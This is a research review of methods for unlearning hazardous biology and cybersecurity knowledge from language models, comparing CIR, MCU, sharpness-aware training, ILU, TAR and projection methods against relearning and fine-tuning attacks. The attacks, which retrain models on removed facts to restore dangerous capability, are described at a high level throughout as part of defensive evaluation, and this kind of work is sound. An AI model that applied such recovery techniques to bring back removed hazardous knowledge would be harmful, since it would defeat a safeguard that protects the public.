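Weight distortion resisted recovery well after a single epoch, but it lowered test accuracy by about four points, and forget-set accuracy still ended roughly ten points above the retrained model's. The most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy. On a set of larger images, the distance penalty left forget-set accuracy at 84.4%, and retain-set training then lowered it to 73.9%, compared with 93.4% for SCRUB and 63.5% for the retrained model. With the same settings on ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights, the penalty no longer resisted recovery.

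These methods also need a retain set that covers everything the model should keep. For the classifier, that is the other 49,500 pictures. For a language model, it would be close to the whole pretraining data.

### Distance without removal

In language models, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found that the distance a model's weights move is a poor predictor of relearning. One of their controls added noise to every MLP weight of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, which moved it a distance of 404, close to the 443 for their own pruning method. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 74.0%.

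Distance also failed to predict how well removal would last among methods that did remove content. In a Llama model with one billion weights, an earlier pruning method moved the weights by 121 and the new one by 81, at nearly the same utility. More content returned after the earlier method, where extraction strength rose by an average of 0.079, compared with 0.058 after the new one.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Siddiqui and colleagues added noise and then retrained the network, whereas the Qwen control had no such retraining. Distance may help only when retraining replaces what the noise destroyed, and repairing a large language model that way may take too much compute.

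### Leaving shared representations alone

Sondej and Yang (2025) take a nearly opposite view in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They argue that removals fail because they damage representations that harmful and harmless content share. Later training on harmless text repairs the shared part, and the removed content comes back with it.

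For a single word position, the update to a weight matrix is −η g aᵀ, where a is the activation entering the layer, g is the gradient at the layer's output and η is the learning rate. Many texts share much of a and g, so an update for one text also affects others. In a small Llama model, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it affected the France sentence itself.

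Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 0) for the France sentence and (3, 0, 1) for the Spain sentence, where the first number is the shared part. An update computed from the France activation changes the layer's response to France in proportion to 3×3 + 1×1 = 10, and its response to Spain in proportion to 3×3 = 9. If we set the shared number to zero before computing the update, the effects fall to 1 and 0, so the update is weaker but no longer changes the response to Spain.

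CIR does this with principal component analysis. At each MLP layer it trains, it finds the directions along which activations and gradients vary most across the forget texts. It then removes 24 of these activation directions, 36 of these gradient directions and the average direction from each update. Sondej and Yang pair CIR with a loss they call MLP breaking, which pushes each MLP's output towards a right angle with its original output.

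Their claim about durability rests on 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same relearning attack. They marked the point in each run where the loss on the retain data had risen by 0.1%. Relearning never raised accuracy above its level at that point, so it reversed only the forgetting that came later. But they chose 0.1% by trial and error, as the highest threshold at which this pattern held, so the same runs cannot confirm it. In a separate test, letting the loss on Wikipedia text rise by 1% instead of 0.1% brought little further lasting removal, which fits the claim.

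The test of CIR used Deeb and Roger's design on Llama 3.1 8B. After unlearning, the model was trained for 100 epochs on 80% of the removed facts and tested on the rest. CIR was stopped when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, while the other methods were allowed a 3% rise. After relearning, the drop in accuracy from CIR was 80 times as large as the drop from the best other method on biology, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. These ratios are so large partly because the other methods had almost no lasting effect. The test sets were small, with about 22 biology questions and 33 cybersecurity questions.

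CIR treats whatever is common across texts as harmless. This is reasonable for isolated facts, but Sondej and Yang warn that CIR would not work unchanged for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may show up in many texts.

### Why large components return first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured which directions unlearning changes and which ones relearning restores. Most of the change from unlearning was along a few dominant components, the directions along which activations vary most. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor components.

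Their explanation is that many training examples push the model along the same dominant directions, so both unlearning and relearning act there first. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change along a direction that relearning reverses in T steps:

share ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. When relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, cσ²T is about 4.6. For the other direction it is 0.046, which gives a share of 4.5%.

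By this formula, changing minor components delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. Xiao and colleagues also argue that minor components carry details of particular examples, so gradients from other examples mostly cancel out there. That argument applies to training on related facts, but not on the removed facts themselves. The derivation also assumes small weight changes and later data with the same dominant directions as the forget set, which may not hold for a customer's documents.

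Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B before and after 100 epochs of training on 80% of the removed facts. It also includes results for sharpness-aware training, which is explained below. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU.

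| Removal | Cybersecurity | Biology | MMLU after each removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8% / 58.7% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 60.4% / 60.3% |
| With sharpness-aware training | 25.6% → 47.4% | 21.8% → 48.5% | 58.0% / 57.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0% / 64.8% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7% / 64.5% |
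| With CIR and sharpness-aware training | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 65.3% / 64.9% |

CIR made the largest difference and kept almost all of the model's general knowledge. MCU helped little by itself but more when combined with CIR. Differences of a few points may be noise, because the test sets held only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions. For example, raising the number of removed components from two to four changed biology accuracy after relearning from 36.7% to 24.3%. MCU also lowered accuracy after relearning in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, on all three sets of facts that Xiao and colleagues tried, which is better evidence for its effect.

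### Looking for a flat region

Sharpness-aware training aims for weights where the model has forgotten the content and small changes do not bring it back. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, express the aim as maximising

min L(θ + δ) over all changes δ no longer than ρ,

where L is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set. Suppose two unlearned models both have a loss of 5, and the most damaging change of length ρ lowers it to 1 in one model and to 4.8 in the other. Gradient ascent treats the two models alike, while sharpness-aware training prefers the one that stays at 4.8. In practice, each step approximates the most damaging change with a single gradient calculation.

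Choi and colleagues caution that this stability covers small changes to the weights and does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks. The length of the later training seems to matter a lot. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Zephyr-7B for one epoch on 60 texts from the forget set. This raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 48% to 63% after unlearning with ordinary NPO, but only from 44% to 46% after NPO with sharpness-aware training.

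In the much longer test by Xiao and colleagues, the same combination gave no protection on cybersecurity, where accuracy rose from 27.7% back to 57.7%. The benefit also varied with the removal method. Adding sharpness-aware training to MLP breaking and CIR gave the best cybersecurity result in the table but a slightly worse biology result than CIR alone. Adding it to RMU and CIR lowered biology accuracy after relearning from 47.6% to 33.0%, but MMLU fell from 63.7% to 57.2%.

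### Preparing for unrelated fine-tuning

Most of these tests trained the model on part of the removed content. Wang and colleagues looked mainly at what an ordinary customer might do. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty that they compute on one unrelated dataset, usually GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The penalty is

λ × (dℓ/dw at w = 1)²,

where ℓ is the loss on the mathematics problems and w is an imaginary number that multiplies the model's output. If the derivative is zero, slightly scaling the output up or down would not improve the answers. The hope is that fine-tuning then has less reason to disturb the removal. But the penalty constrains only one number, while fine-tuning can change billions of weights, so it is not obvious why it should work so well.

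Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models separately on six tasks, including mathematics, news classification and paraphrase detection. They stopped each run once accuracy on the new task changed by less than 1% over three epochs. The table shows Zephyr's accuracy on the hazardous questions, averaged over the six tasks and over three points during each run.

| Removal | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning | MMLU before fine-tuning |
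|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 63% | 58.2% |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 57.5% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 57.6% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 56.7% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 55.5% |

This is the most direct evidence here about benign fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks undid most of RMU's removal, and ILU prevented nearly all of that recovery with little loss in MMLU or in final accuracy on the new tasks. ILU also worked on five tasks that its penalty had not used. Adding more datasets to the penalty did not help. Five of the six tasks have short answers, such as a category, so long training on open-ended text could have a different effect.

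ILU held up less well than sharpness-aware training when the later training used the removed content itself. After one epoch of training on the 60 forget-set texts, accuracy rose from 32% to 46% with RMU plus ILU, and from 34% to 40% with RMU plus sharpness-aware training. The best choice depends on which later training the developer expects.

Wang and colleagues also tested TAR, an earlier method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during removal. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, NPO with ILU and TAR both held average accuracy at about 30% during the six tasks, compared with 39% for NPO alone. TAR took 7,442 minutes to run, against 118 for ILU. But when Siddiqui and colleagues combined TAR with three removal methods in image classifiers, it added no resistance in any of them, so success in one kind of model is weak evidence of success in another.

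The ILU results are also hard to reconcile with a general 0.1% rule. NPO with ILU lowered the Llama 3 model's MMLU score from 62.4% to 57.7%, but the removal still held. Removal by weight distortion also lasted, even though it damaged the classifier. Sondej and Yang measured damage by the rise in retain loss and retrained the model on some of the removed facts, so their rule may apply mainly to that kind of training. Alternatively, damage may make a removal fragile only when repairing the model also restores the removed content.

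### Projecting the content out

Later removals can also partly undo earlier ones. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove biology knowledge from LLaMA2-7B, which lowered its accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. Removing chemistry next raised biology accuracy to 41.1%, and then removing physics raised it to 44.7%. In most layers, the gradients for different removals pointed in partly opposite directions.

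Their alternative inserts a projection after selected MLP layers,

P = I − QᵀQ,

where the rows of Q are directions that matter for the forget set and, at the start, are perpendicular to the activations on 200 retain examples. Training then adjusts Q. Because P × P = P, applying the projection again changes nothing, and no later layer can distinguish two activations that differ only along the removed directions.

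That loss of information is irreversible only at those layers and along those directions. Earlier layers could learn to express the content in other directions. The method trains only the projection, so anyone who can delete the projection gets the original model back, as with other edits that leave the stored weights unchanged.

Wu, Wei and colleagues removed one biology topic, on genes and traits, and then fine-tuned the model for five epochs on two neighbouring topics. Accuracy on the removed topic ended at 38.3%, compared with at least 50.6% for the other methods. In a separate series of four removals, they measured the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remained afterwards. This share was 0.905 higher on two other subjects than on the removed ones, so the model kept at least 90% of its advantage on those two, unless it did worse than guessing on the removed subjects.

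### Do these methods still need a location?

Weight distortion and the distance penalty disturb the whole network, so they don't require locating the target. CIR and MCU can be used without knowing which components hold the target, but they do require finding the directions to leave alone. MCU finds these once, in the original model. CIR finds them again after every epoch of unlearning because they drift, so it still involves tracking, though only during the removal.

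Finding the right directions to protect seems to matter. Xiao and colleagues replaced MCU's dominant components with the same number of random directions while keeping MLP breaking and CIR. Accuracy after relearning was lower with the dominant components than with random directions, at 31.6% versus 37.6% for cybersecurity and 26.4% versus 29.7% for biology.

Sondej and Yang also tested CIR on different layers, using the Circuit Breakers loss to remove cybersecurity facts from one group of layers at a time. Without CIR, accuracy after relearning was between 55.2% and 57.3% whichever group they changed. With CIR, it was 43.7% for layers 6 to 12 and between 51.0% and 52.9% for the other groups. Switching to the MLP breaking loss lowered accuracy for layers 6 to 12 to 37.4%. In this test, the choice of layers made almost no difference unless CIR made the update selective. Sondej and Yang found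 the best layers by trying each group and relearning afterwards, and did not test whether a localization method would have picked the same ones.

Pruning can target individual weights. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues pruned 3% of the MLP weights in the one-billion-weight Llama model, using a score to select those that matter more to the forget set. The pruned model had a utility of 0.405, compared with 0.593 for a model that had never seen the forget set. Its extraction strength rose from 0.062 to 0.099 after an epoch of training on retain data. Three simpler scores, which favoured large weights, reduced utility to zero. The choice of weights therefore determined whether the model remained usable, but without a test that pruned the same number of weights at random, we can't tell how much that choice contributed to durability.
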